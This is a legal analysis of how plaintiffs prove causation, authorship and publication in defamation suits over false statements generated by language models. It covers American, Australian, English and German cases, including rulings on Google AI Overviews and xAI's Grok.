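# Proving Causation in Defamation Claims over False Statements Generated by Language Models

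## What a plaintiff must prove when a model invents an accusation

Defamation law lets a person or business sue over a false statement of fact that damages their reputation. Courts developed it for human speakers. Since 2023, people in several countries have brought defamation claims over text generated by large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and the AI Overviews that Google places above its search results. These models sometimes describe an arrest, a lawsuit or a conviction that never happened. A "false output" is any false statement of fact about a real person or business in text that a model generated. One that the model made up is commonly called a "hallucination".

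In most of these cases, nobody disputes that the statement was false, according to *Defamation in the AI Era*, a memorandum by the American law firm Quinn Emanuel. The plaintiff's harder task is to connect the statement to the developer (the company that builds and runs the model), to a reader, and to a loss.

### From a search to a lost client

In *Murray v. Alphabet*, a Utah man sued Google's parent company. Murray alleges that Google's AI Overview accused him of sex crimes, that no website had made the accusations, and that Google's software composed them itself. Reason's *Large Libel Models Strike Again?* described the complaint in May 2026, when the case had just moved to federal court.

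Murray says people then read it, and strangers stopped him in stores and gas stations to ask about the "charges". His partner's family confronted him, he says, and his house cleaners quit after their mother learned of the accusations. By his account, she called him a sex offender and admitted telling others in town that he was one. Murray says he has since lost clients and contracts and may go bankrupt.

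No court has tested any of this yet, and Murray could be right about the false output and still lose on another part of the claim. The mother may have heard a rumor and never seen Google's summary. A client may have left over price. Google may persuade a judge that it took reasonable care, or that sensible people don't treat an AI summary as fact.

### The elements of defamation

Defamation in the United States is mostly state law, inside limits that the Supreme Court has drawn from the First Amendment. The states word the elements, the separate things a plaintiff must prove, in different ways. Quinn Emanuel boils them down to four:

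- the defendant published the statement to a third party;
- it was a false statement of fact about the plaintiff;
- the defendant made it with the required degree of fault;
- it harmed the plaintiff's reputation.

In defamation law, a statement is "published" once someone other than the person it concerns has read it, so a chatbot's answer to a single user can qualify, provided the court regards the developer as the speaker.

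Delaware lists the elements differently. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026), the trial judge who let the activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google go ahead, listed a defamatory statement, publication, a reference to the plaintiff, the third party's understanding that the statement is defamatory, and injury. Tennessee's version, which Google wanted the judge to apply, includes fault in the definition, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false, recklessly disregarded its truth, or was negligent. None of these lists names causation as a separate element, but the wording of the other elements requires it, since the plaintiff must show that a statement made with fault caused harm.

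The degree of fault a plaintiff must prove depends on who is suing. A private person or business usually has to show negligence, meaning that the defendant didn't take reasonable care to determine whether the statement was true. A public figure has to show actual malice, a standard the Supreme Court set in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). Actual malice means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and it doesn't require spite. The plaintiff must prove it by clear and convincing evidence, a heavier burden than the usual civil standard of "more likely than not".

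Some plaintiffs fall in between. A limited-purpose public figure is prominent in a particular field or controversy and must prove actual malice for statements connected with it. The law firm Haynes Boone reports that the radio host Mark Walters was in this group when he sued OpenAI. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) puts James Keene, a former FBI operative suing Google, in the same group. A regional contractor such as Wolf River Electric, which is suing Google in Minnesota, probably counts as a private figure.

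The plaintiff's status can also determine which damages are available. For certain grave accusations, many states allow presumed damages, which compensate a plaintiff for lost reputation without proof that any was lost. But Quinn Emanuel warns that if the statement involves a matter of public concern, even a private plaintiff may have to prove actual malice to get them. The firm therefore expects that most people suing over false outputs will have to prove actual losses and show that the statement caused them.

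### How a model produces a false statement

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, the developer adjusts the model on an enormous body of text until it gives good estimates of which token comes next after any given sequence. To answer a prompt, the software computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole answer of *n* tokens is therefore a product:

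P(answer | prompt) = P(w₁ | prompt) × P(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | prompt, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

No term in that product represents whether the statement is true. True statements often score well because the training text repeated them many times. When a person hardly appears in the training text, the model relies mostly on how similar sentences usually continue. Developers add further training that makes a model more likely to state that it lacks the information. This reduces false outputs but does not guarantee that any particular sentence is correct.

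A model usually picks each word partly by chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after the words "Murray was" a model gives "charged" a probability of 1 percent. Of 10,000 separately generated answers that reach those words, about 100 will continue with "charged", and the rest of the sentence will tend to be about a crime. The other 9,900 users see nothing wrong. Eugene Volokh, a law professor at UCLA, encountered this variation in 2023. He wrote on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, that ChatGPT gave him different answers when he asked it the questions that others said had produced false statements. His own attempt then produced apparently false accusations, with apparently spurious quotations attributed to Reuters and the *Washington Post*.

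Search products add a step called retrieval. The software finds relevant web pages, copies passages from them into the prompt, and has the model write a summary. Having the correct words in the prompt makes the model more likely to repeat them. But the summary is still new text, generated token by token, and it can join passages about two different people or contain a sentence that none of the passages supports. According to Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*, Wolf River alleges this kind of error, saying that none of the pages Google cited reported the government lawsuit that the AI Overview described.

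The law firm Quinn Emanuel describes language models as designed to generate text, not retrieve it, and advises developers to keep explaining this to judges. That description fits a chatbot answering from its training alone, but it fits Google's AI Overviews poorly. At least four of the nine American suits concern search engine summaries.

### Invention, confusion and misreading

False outputs come about in different ways, and the differences affect what a plaintiff can prove.

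A model can also invent an accusation that has no source. Murray alleges this, and it happened to Walters, whom ChatGPT linked to an embezzlement claim that nobody had made. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee made the same complaint in a letter to Google's chief executive in October 2025. Gemma, a Google model intended for software developers, had produced a story accusing her of sexual misconduct with a state trooper during a 1987 election campaign, although she did not run for the state senate until 1998. Google withdrew Gemma from its AI Studio website, and Blackburn did not take her complaint to court.

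A model can also attach true facts to the wrong person. Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, sued Microsoft for $25 million in 2023 because Bing had merged his biography with that of Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. Bing's summary introduced the educator as "The Aerospace Professor" and continued, "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison". Each statement was true of one of the men, but "however" made them read as facts about the same person. A Munich court found a similar mix-up in an AI Overview that tied two publishers to scams, according to *Google found responsible for AI generated search results*, though its order against Google is preliminary (UTS, 2026). Confusion may also explain Wolf River's case, in which an output added the company to the defendants in a Minnesota action against several other solar firms, according to Mealey's *Google Removes Defamation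 Action Targeting AI Overview* (2025).

In a misreading, the model's output draws on a real source about the right person but misstates its content. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused Sergii Grybniak, who had sold crypto tokens to nearly 200 investors, of fraud and of selling unregistered securities. A federal judge ruled against him on registration but left the fraud allegations for trial. Grybniak then settled without admitting anything and paid a $100,000 penalty. He has now sued Google and X over outputs stating that a federal court had ruled that he committed fraud. In *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), Volokh compared the documents with the text from Grok, X's chatbot. The part attributing the accusation to the SEC seemed true to him, but the part attributing it to a court seemed wrong. He points out that newspapers face this type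 of claim all the time.

Brian Hood's complaint resembles Grybniak's, although no retrieved page was involved. Hood, an Australian mayor, had helped expose a bribery scandal at a company owned by the country's central bank. ChatGPT correctly linked him to the scandal but falsely said he had gone to prison for it. In 2023 he threatened to sue OpenAI, which would have been among the first such cases anywhere, but he never did.

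In cases of confusion or misreading, the plaintiff can compare the source with the output and show where they differ. An invented accusation has no source to compare, and any explanation for it is in the developer's records. Misreading does have a drawback for the plaintiff. Because the SEC really did accuse Grybniak of fraud, Google and X can argue that the true part of the story had already caused most of the damage.

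### Five links and two questions

Put in the order in which events happen, a claim over a false output has five links.

1. The words are the company's. The plaintiff has to pin them on the developer, and not on the user who typed the prompt or the websites that supplied the raw material. A federal statute, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, shields websites from liability for content that someone else provided, and courts have not settled how it applies to generated text.
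2. Someone else read them. Murray's screenshots show what the software displayed, but he needs a reader other than himself.
3. Readers took them as fact. Walters had a reader, a journalist, who doubted the output from the start and soon established that it was false.
4. The company's fault produced them. Here the plaintiff needs negligence or actual malice, and also some reason to think that a more careful company would not have put out the statement.
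5. Harm followed. A client left, an employer withdrew an offer or a reputation sank, and the words were the reason.

Causation in these cases covers both what led the model to produce the false statement and what harm the statement caused. Lawyers apply the but-for test to each question, asking whether the result would have happened without the alleged cause. For the first, they ask whether the model would still have produced the statement if the developer had taken proper care. For the second, they ask whether, for example, a client who left would have stayed if she had never seen it. Developers hold the logs, training records and files of earlier complaints that bear on the first question. The evidence on the second comes from customers, relatives and employers, who know why they acted as they did.

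In Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025), two lawyers write that proving falsity and reputational harm requires technical transparency into how the model generated the statement. This overstates what is needed to prove harm. A customer who canceled a contract can testify to what she read and why she canceled without knowing anything about training data. The technical record matters for proving fault, and for establishing what the software displayed if nobody kept a copy.

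### The suits so far

How much each of these cases has established depends on how far it has progressed. A suit begins with a complaint, which gives only the plaintiff's side. If the plaintiff filed in state court, a defendant from another state can often remove the case to federal court. Large companies tend to prefer federal court, partly because its judges have a reputation for dismissing cases more readily. Google tried to remove the Wolf River case but missed the deadline, so a judge sent it back to state court in January 2026 (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

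A motion to dismiss, a request to end the case at once, usually comes next. The judge decides it as if the plaintiff's factual allegations were true. Adams explained that a claim survives in Delaware if success is possible. Federal judges require it to be plausible, which is more than possible and less than probable. A plaintiff who survives this motion has proved nothing yet but gains access to discovery, when each side can compel the other to hand over evidence. After discovery, either side can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial because no factual dispute requires one. Only what is left goes to a jury. Walters got past the motion to dismiss in January 2024 and lost at summary judgment in May 2025.

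| Plaintiff | Defendant | Alleged falsehood | Court and latest known stage, December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Walters | OpenAI | Faced an embezzlement claim | Georgia state court; summary judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 | Haynes Boone |
| Jeffery Battle | Microsoft | Went to prison for seditious conspiracy | Federal court, Maryland; on hold since the judge ordered arbitration in October 2024 | Quinn Emanuel |
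| Wolf River Electric | Google | Faced a suit by the state attorney general | Minnesota state court, since January 2026 | The Volokh Conspiracy |
| Robby Starbuck | Meta | Took part in the January 6, 2021 Capitol riot | Delaware state court; settled, August 2025 | Haynes Boone |
| James Keene | Google | Is serving a life sentence for murder | Federal court, Illinois; amended complaint, October 2026 | Bot Mutiny |
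| Robby Starbuck | Google | Committed sexual assault and other crimes | Delaware state court; motion to dismiss denied, July 2026 | Adams |
| Murray | Alphabet (Google) | Faced sex crime allegations | Federal court, after removal in May 2026; no ruling reported | Reason |
| Sergii Grybniak | Google | Committed fraud, according to a court ruling | Filed by June 2026; no ruling reported | The Volokh Conspiracy |
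| Sergii Grybniak | X | Committed fraud, according to a court ruling | Filed by June 2026; no ruling reported | The Volokh Conspiracy |

Volokh counted Grybniak's suits as the eighth and ninth of their kind in American courts, which matches the table. There may be a tenth. Reason's *Large Libel Models*, a running list of posts on the subject, showed none in November 2026, but it also omits Murray, so the absence of a tenth suit from the list is weak evidence that none exists. A broader definition would include a January 2026 class action against xAI, the company behind Grok. The plaintiff argues that sexualized fake images defamed her by giving the impression that they were real photographs of her.

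Cases outside the United States are more varied. The fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google in Canada over an AI Overview that described him as a sex offender. The Indian news agency ANI alleges in the Delhi High Court that ChatGPT attributed fabricated material to it, including an interview that never took place. In Ireland, the broadcaster Dave Fanning sued Microsoft and an Indian news site in 2024. The site had used a chatbot to write an article about a sexual misconduct trial and added Fanning's photograph, and Microsoft's MSN portal carried the article. Fanning's case has an advantage over most of the others because a human editor or a conventional publisher was involved at nearly every step.

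No American court appears to have awarded damages for a false output. Feiner's *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on* cited a *Wall Street Journal* statement to that effect in 2025. *Who pays when AI is wrong?*, a *New York Times* article reprinted in The Star, reported that no case had reached a jury as of November 2025. The table is consistent with both statements. Of its nine cases, one ended in a judgment for the developer, one settled, one went to arbitration, and six have no reported trial. Nina Brown, a media law scholar at Syracuse University, told the *Times* that she expected companies to settle any case in which they looked vulnerable. If she is right, the published rulings will come disproportionately from weak claims. Walters, who conceded that the output had not harmed him, had a very weak claim.

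## Earlier cases on automated systems and whose words they produce

Because there are so few rulings on chatbots, lawyers on both sides argue from older cases. Since at least 2009, judges have had to decide who is responsible for words that software displayed and no employee wrote or read. Most of those cases concerned search engines, and one concerned a database of company records.

A developer can argue that the speaker was the user who wrote the prompt, or the source of the words, meaning the websites that supplied the training text or, in a search product, the pages that the software copied into the prompt. How much this helps the developer varies by country. English and Australian common law treats everyone who takes part in communicating a statement as a possible publisher of it. A plaintiff can therefore sue both the newspaper and the newsagent over one article, and Google gains little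 by showing that a website also published the words. In the United States, who provided the words can decide the case, because Section 230 immunity covers only information that someone else provided. German courts ask whether the operator is presenting its own content or passing on someone else's.

### Search snippets in England and Australia

A snippet is the line or two of text under a link in a list of search results. The search software copies it from the linked page, sometimes joining separate fragments with ellipses.

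Metropolitan International Schools, a British company, sold distance-learning courses, including a video game development course called Train2Game. It sued Google in London because searches for the course produced a snippet containing the words "new SCAM", which Google's software had taken from a forum on an American website. In *Metropolitan International Schools v. Designtechnica* (2009), Mr Justice Eady ruled that Google had not published the snippet, because a publisher at common law needed some knowing involvement in communicating the particular words. A program had produced the snippet in response to a user's search term, and nobody at Google had chosen or seen it, so the judge called Google a facilitator.

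Eady reached the same conclusion for the period after the company complained. He reasoned that a website owner can take a page down, but Google could not guarantee that the words would never reappear, because it had no control over what future users would type. Google was also already blocking the addresses it knew about.

Australian judges focused on the system's design. Milorad Trkulja, a Melbourne man who was shot and wounded in a restaurant in 2004, sued Google over image search results that linked him to organized crime. A jury found for him in 2012, and he won A$200,000. Google argued that it could not have published results that no human at the company had seen. Justice David Beach let the verdict stand, reasoning that Google had built its systems to produce such results on request and so intended to publish what they produced. He compared the company to a newsagent selling a paper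 that contains a defamatory article.

Posts on Ripoff Report, an American complaints site, accused Janice Duffy, a researcher in Adelaide, of stalking psychics, and Google searches for her name brought up snippets repeating the accusation. Duffy complained to Google, which left the results up. In *Google v. Duffy* (2017), the Full Court of the Supreme Court of South Australia held that Google was a secondary publisher, like a newsagent, and became liable once it had notice and a reasonable time to act. Google lost the defense of innocent dissemination, which protects a distributor who neither knew nor should have known about the defamatory words. Duffy kept her award of A$100,000 plus interest.

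Trkulja meanwhile sued a second time, over photographs of him that appeared in results for searches about Melbourne's criminal underworld and over autocomplete suggestions. An appeal court in Victoria dismissed the case, but the High Court of Australia reinstated it in *Trkulja v. Google* (2018). The High Court held it strongly arguable that Google was a publisher because it intentionally participated in communicating the results. The judges decided only that the claim could go to trial, so the case is weaker authority than *Duffy*.

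In *Google v. Defteros* (2022), the High Court limited search engines' liability for articles they link to. George Defteros, a Melbourne lawyer, had faced charges of conspiracy to murder, which prosecutors later dropped. Google kept linking to a newspaper article about his arrest after he objected, and he won A$40,000 at trial. The High Court reversed by five to two, because a link only helps a reader reach an article that someone else has published. Defteros had not complained about the wording of the search result itself, so the decision leaves room for claims like Duffy's over defamatory snippets.

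An Australian incident from 2025 shows how an AI summary differs from the search result in *Defteros*. The *Sydney Morning Herald* credited one of its graphic designers for illustrating a story about a historical child murder, in which a politician had named the suspect under parliamentary privilege. According to UTS, Google's AI summary then identified the designer as the alleged murderer. Google quickly corrected the error, and no court ruled on it. A link to the story would have led readers to the correct credit. The false statement existed only in Google's summary, so an Australian court following Beach and *Duffy* would have little difficulty finding that Google published it.

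### O'Kroley and Section 230

An American statute protects Google's search snippets. Colin O'Kroley sued Google for $19.2 trillion after he searched for his own name and found a snippet that placed the words "indecency with a child" next to the name of a lawsuit he had once brought. Nobody had accused him of such a crime. The snippet came from a digest of Texas court decisions that listed his lawsuit directly after a criminal case, and Google's software had joined the end of one entry to the beginning of the next.

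In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act to reject the claim. Congress passed the section in 1996, after a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's post because it moderated its message boards. Under the section, courts may not treat the provider of an "interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". The statute defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information.

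Courts have asked whether a service materially contributed to what made the content unlawful, because under a literal reading of "in part" a website would lose its immunity whenever it altered a user's text. The leading example is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), about a site that matched people looking for shared housing. The site required users to answer questions about their sex, sexual orientation and children. Another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, held it partly responsible for those answers, but not for what users chose to write in an open comments box. The Sixth Circuit applied the same test to O'Kroley's snippet and held that Google did not become an author by making small automated changes, such as removing spaces and altering the font, or by leaving the result up after he complained.

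The facts in O'Kroley's case resemble those of an AI Overview that mixes up two people. Both entries in the Texas digest were accurate, and the false impression came from where Google's software cut the text. Google still won because every word on the screen was someone else's. If the software had written "O'Kroley faced a charge of indecency with a child", it would have produced a sentence that the digest did not contain.

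### Applying Section 230 to generated text

Volokh thinks Section 230 does not protect a developer whose model generates a new accusation. In Reason's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI*, he repeats an argument he first made in 2023: a plaintiff suing an AI company treats it as the speaker of information that the company itself provided, not information provided by "another," as the statute requires. Congress chose to protect intermediaries from liability for other people's messages, he argues, but not companies that create new ones. Software that assembles an accusation word by word, out of text that lacks it, materially contributes to the unlawfulness. He adds that in an ordinary Section 230 case, the plaintiff can at least in theory sue the person who wrote the post, whereas if immunity covered invented accusations, there would be nobody to sue.

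A developer can respond that Section 230's definition of protected services includes those that supply software to "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content" and to organize or translate it. Summarizing web pages can fairly be described as digesting content. A plaintiff can reply that the definition determines only who counts as an interactive computer service. A company can be one and still be the content provider for particular words, as Roommates.com was.

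The best precedent for Google is probably *Marshall's Locksmith v. Google* (2019). Legitimate locksmiths complained that search engines displayed scam competitors on their maps, placing pins at exact spots even when a scammer had given only a vague location. The search engines had created the pins themselves, but the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., granted them immunity because they had used a neutral process to convert the scammers' information into a different form. Google could similarly describe an AI Overview as third-party information converted into prose.

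The comparison works only if the conversion preserves the information. If a web page falsely reports that a contractor has been sued and the AI Overview accurately paraphrases it, the accusation came from the page, and Google has a reasonable claim to immunity. Wolf River alleges that none of the cited pages reported such a suit. If that is true, the accusation had no other provider. Grybniak's cases involve both kinds of statement. The SEC's fraud allegation had a source, but the court's supposed finding of fraud did not, so a judge could grant immunity for the first and refuse it for the second.

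Developers can also argue that the user provided the content. Someone who asks a chatbot for a news story in which a named neighbor steals a car has supplied the accusation, and a court might well treat that person as the content provider. But a user who types a name and asks who the person is has supplied only the name. The training text is a weaker candidate than either the user or a retrieved page, because millions of people wrote it and none of them provided an accusation that first appeared in the model's output.

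Judges have hinted at whether Section 230 protects AI output but have not decided the question. At the Supreme Court's 2023 hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch said that AI which composes poetry or polemics goes beyond digesting content and would not be protected. The Court then resolved the case without interpreting Section 230. In 2024 the appeals court in Philadelphia held that TikTok's recommendations of other people's videos were TikTok's own expression and fell outside the section, a narrower view of immunity than other appeals courts have taken. OpenAI did not raise Section 230 against Walters, so the first American judgment on a false AI output did not settle whether the section applies.

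### Germany: from autocomplete to Grok

German judges have the most experience with text composed by software. In 2013 the Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court, heard a complaint about Google's autocomplete, which suggests ways to finish a search query. The founder of a business that sold food supplements and cosmetics online had found that typing his name produced the suggestions "Scientology" and "Betrug" (fraud). Google's program drew these pairings from what earlier users had typed, so those users, rather than Google, could easily be seen as the source of the words.

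The court nevertheless attributed the suggestions to Google (case VI ZR 269/12). According to a Munich court's 2026 summary, it reasoned that Google's service was not purely technical, automatic and passive. Google processed users' queries with its own program, which formed the combinations, and offered them as its own suggestions. But the court did not require Google to check suggestions in advance, and held it liable only if it failed to act after learning of a violation.

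In February 2024, the Regional Court of Kiel ruled on a business information website that used software to collect notices from public registers and match them to companies (6 O 151/23). The software attached an accurate notice about another firm to the plaintiff, so the website reported that a solvent business was facing deletion from the register for lack of assets. Bing made a similar error when it merged information about two people named Battle. The website's operator argued that no human had been involved. The court granted an injunction, reasoning that the operator had chosen to publish through this software and had made the resulting content its own.

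In September 2025 a court applied similar reasoning to a chatbot. xAI's Grok replies publicly to users from its own account on X. On August 6, 2025, it gave a German user a list of organizations that supposedly relied heavily on state money. The list included Campact, an association that runs political campaigns, with the comment that a high share of its funds came from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any public money, directly or indirectly.

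The Hamburg regional court (*Landgericht*) ordered xAI to stop spreading the claim about Campact (LG Hamburg, 2025). Because the claim damaged Campact's reputation, xAI had to prove it was true, and the company offered no evidence. The court gave two reasons why AI authorship made no difference. First, users of X would not discount the account's statements because software had written them, especially since Grok's output described its answers as based on facts. Second, xAI ran the account, so it had adopted the statements by presenting them there.

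The order is weak precedent. It is preliminary, the court issued it without an oral hearing, and its reasoning on AI takes up three short paragraphs. The judges did not discuss the user whose post had prompted the reply. The court could also find adoption more easily than it could for a private chat, because the words appeared under an account that xAI operated, much like a post from a company's press office.

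### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

The fullest judgment so far on whose words generated text contains is *26 O 869/26*, decided on May 28, 2026. The two plaintiffs belong to a publishing group in Munich. One combines twelve publishing brands and sells their output through the online shop Verlagshaus24. The other, a subsidiary, publishes books and magazines on technology and history as GeraMond.

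When users typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche" (scam). On January 20, 2026, searching for the name with that word produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It then listed features of the supposed scam: customers stumbled into paid subscriptions, and the firm ignored letters and kept changing its name to escape identification. The overview ended with advice, including not to pay unjustified demands. A search six days later produced a different text with a new accusation, that the shop sent unexpected bills for "Premium Gold Packages" after phone calls that many people could not remember.

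The software had mixed the publishers up with other firms. Both overviews cited an article in which a law firm warned about another business and did not mention the plaintiffs. The German book trade association stated in an affidavit that the plaintiffs had no connection with those firms, and Google produced nothing to show otherwise.

The publishers' lawyers emailed Google on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they filled in. On February 10 the search still produced a similar overview. On February 24 Google asked for more information. The overview later changed, and users saw a note that the shop should not be confused with a dubious company mentioned in a similar context.

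#### Why the judges called it Google's own statement

German law entitles a person whose rights are under attack to an injunction against the *Störer* (literally "disturber") who causes the interference. This claim does not depend on fault, according to the German text of the judgment, LG München I (2026). A disturber is direct if its own conduct causes the interference and indirect if it contributes to someone else's. The Federal Court of Justice has treated ordinary search engines as indirect disturbers. Under its 2018 ruling on search results (VI ZR 489/16), they must act only after specific notice of a violation that is obvious at first glance. Google claimed to be an indirect disturber and argued that the publishers' complaints had revealed no obvious violation.

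Munich Regional Court I (2026) held that Google was a direct disturber. Google's AI overview presented its material in its own words and under its own headings, with an opening "Yes" and a section of advice that appeared on none of the linked pages. The judges put more weight on the overview's claims that were not in the search results, above all the link between the publishers and the other firms. Google had to accept the results as its own because it had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and only Google could influence the algorithms behind it.

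The judges then explained why the two Federal Court rulings did not apply. The higher court had spared search engines a duty to check because they cannot investigate the truth of millions of pages by strangers, and the internet would be unusable without them. Neither reason applied to an AI Overview, since Google can compare the summary with the pages beneath it without contacting anyone, and people can navigate the internet without the summary. Google argued at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but it offered no evidence. The overview also differed from an autocomplete suggestion because it formulated an answer instead of proposing a question.

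The publishers could not sue the websites, because none of them had made the accusation. If Google had to react only to obvious violations, the victim of a false statement that took some research to refute would have no remedy against anyone. Volokh makes the same argument about Section 230.

Google had a better case on some of the smaller accusations. It produced customer reviews complaining of unfriendly service and of subscriptions that customers had paid for and not received, so some of these statements may have had a source. The judges rejected this defense because Google had adopted the claims by writing new sentences based on the reviews, and anonymous reviews did not prove the claims true. Read literally, this part of the ruling covers more than hallucinations, since it makes Google liable even for accurately paraphrasing other people's unproven complaints. An American court would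 be least likely to follow this part.

#### Links and warnings

Google also argued that sensible users saw the links, knew that the summary rested on other people's pages, and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges accepted that users might be able to check, but a reader's chance to disprove a statement does not normally excuse the person who made it. German courts already apply that rule to people who read only the front page of a newspaper and to short teasers on websites, provided that the headline or teaser makes sense by itself, as the overview did. The judges added that the summary would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if everyone had to open every link before relying on it.

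The overview's text contained no disclaimer, although accounts of the case sometimes suggest that the court rejected one. An icon beside the overview opened a box with further explanations, but the judges found nothing in the overview itself to indicate that its content might be unreliable, and they relied on that. A prominent warning inside the text might have been harder to dismiss, but the reasoning about front-page readers suggests that it would need to appear right beside the accusation.

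#### What the publishers won, and Google's appeal

The court barred Google from repeating most of the accusations, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It did so even though the original texts had disappeared, because Google had not signed an undertaking backed by a penalty and, by its own account, nobody could rule out that the software would produce the same statements again.

The judges refused to ban the claim that the two publishers worked with a debt collection agency, because it was not damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google and the publishers had not shown it to be false. They also refused to ban the statement that the publishers sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious manner, because they found that neither overview contained it. This is odd, because the last sentence of the first overview, as reproduced in the judgment, uses almost exactly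 those words. Google has to pay 80 percent of the costs.

Google said in June 2026 that it would appeal the German ruling. Connor (2026) reported in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* that the ruling was not yet final. Google says the case concerns "specific and narrow errors" and not the basic way AI Overviews display web content. According to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*, the company had not explained how to distinguish the two. Reports from June and early July describe the appeal as planned, and none records a decision by a higher court. Digital Policy Alert's *Germany* tracker lists the injunction as in force.

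The ruling is a preliminary one from a court of first instance, and other German courts are free to disagree. It awards no damages. It also leaves open whether a developer's duty to check begins only with a complaint. The judges said such a duty might be worth considering, and noted that the publishers had complained. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's commentary, suggests that such a duty may matter more in practice than the finding on authorship. Once someone complains, Google would have to compare the summary with its sources even if the error is not obvious.

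### A different answer in Berlin

Four days after the Munich ruling, another regional court, LG Berlin II (2026), described the same product in nearly opposite terms. A perfume distributor had asked the court to stop Google from naming the distributor's brands in AI-generated answers about "scent twins", cheap imitations of well-known perfumes. The answers listed sellers of imitations and linked to their shops.

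The Berlin judges refused, holding that a reasonably attentive user recognizes the AI Overview as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to create content of its own. Google would not need to distance itself from the text even if the answer did not expressly refer to its sources. In their view, Google also did not steer what the answers contained, which depended entirely on which information published by third parties matched the query.

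The legal question in this trademark case was whether Google had used the brands in its own commercial communication. Google had a good argument that it had not, whoever wrote the sentences, because it sells no perfume. *KI Flash* (2026), another law firm commentary, from SKW Schwarz, therefore treats the two rulings as compatible. On its reading, the deciding factor is how far the text departs from its sources. The perfume answers largely stayed within the search results, while the Munich overview went beyond them.

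The Munich and Berlin decisions are easier to reconcile in their outcomes than in their reasoning. The Munich court said that only Google could influence the algorithms, while the Berlin court said that Google had no determining influence on the content. Both descriptions have some truth in them, since Google designs the system but does not choose the individual sentences. But the Berlin court's premise that the content depends entirely on what third parties have published is wrong for a hallucination, which the perfume company had not alleged. Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach, partly because treating every generated answer as the provider's own could push companies into blocking too much. That worry is reasonable for summaries that report their sources faithfully, but it gives little reason to spare a company from liability when its software generated an accusation that the sources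 did not contain.

### Snippets, autocomplete and generated answers compared

| | Search snippet | Autocomplete suggestion | Generated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software copies | Words from the linked page | Terms that earlier users typed | Names, facts and phrases from retrieved pages, if it retrieved any |
| What it composes | The cut, and the order of the fragments | The pairing of a name with a term | The sentences, and sometimes the accusation itself |
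| Who can correct it | The website's owner, by editing the page; the search engine, by blocking the address | The search engine, by suppressing the pairing | The developer, by filtering the output or changing the system; a website's owner only if the error began on the page |

The principle that carries over best is that automation does not excuse the company that chose it. Beach applied it to image results, the Federal Court of Justice to autocomplete, the Kiel court to a database, and the Hamburg court to a chatbot. Eady is the main exception, and a developer sued in England would certainly cite him, since nobody at the company knows about a particular false output when the software produces it. But Eady's facilitator was helping users find words that a forum had already published, whereas an accusation invented by a model has no earlier publication.

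In 2009, his remark that Google could not guarantee the snippet would stay out of future searches counted in the company's favor. In 2026, the Munich judges treated Google's inability to guarantee that the overview would stay away as a reason to grant the injunction. The remark is even truer of generated text, because the software writes each answer afresh. Whether this helps Google depends on whether a court sees the words as someone else's, which Google can only try to block each time they appear, or as its own, which it can stop producing by withdrawing the feature.

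The argument that a search engine cannot check what strangers write mostly fails for summaries because, as the reasoning given in Munich points out, the sources are available to compare. It fails less clearly for a chatbot that answers from its training alone, because the developer has no short list of pages to compare the answer with. The Munich reasoning about checking would therefore need a different basis. The reasoning about authorship would apply more strongly, since no one else's page is the source of the sentence.

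Courts have also been willing to spare intermediaries because the plaintiff could sue the real author. Under England's Defamation Act 2013, a court cannot hear a claim against someone who was not the author, editor or publisher of a statement unless suing one of those people is not reasonably practicable. When an accusation is invented, the only other person who could be considered its author is the user. That may be fair if the user supplied the accusation in the prompt, but none of the rulings described here treats someone who merely looked up a name as the author. In the Munich case, even the word "scam" came from Google's own suggestion.

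## Showing that someone else read the statement

A company that writes a false accusation is not liable for defamation unless someone other than the victim receives it, because defamation law protects a person's standing with other people. American courts generally define this requirement, called publication, using section 577 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of tort law from the American Law Institute, an organization of judges, professors and practicing lawyers. Section 577 defines publication as communicating defamatory matter "intentionally or by a negligent act" to someone other than the person defamed.

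The words "negligent act" cover someone who carelessly leaves a defamatory letter where a stranger is likely to read it. A plaintiff suing a developer will rarely need that part of the definition, since chatbots are designed to answer whoever types in a question.

Finding out who typed the prompts is the hard part. An answer that only the plaintiff received doesn't count as publication, though Virginia has a partial exception. According to a treatise on Virginia law, *7.3 Publication of the Communication*, words said only to the plaintiff might support a separate claim for "insulting words". Few states have an equivalent claim.

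### Newspaper readers and chatbot users

A newspaper prints the same article in every copy. If a plaintiff proves that the paper circulated, courts presume that somebody read the article, so the plaintiff doesn't have to produce a reader. In the Starbuck ruling, Adams cited a 2024 federal appeals decision, *Fernandez v. RentGrow*, for this rule. The appeals court had traced the rule to a Louisiana case from 1919.

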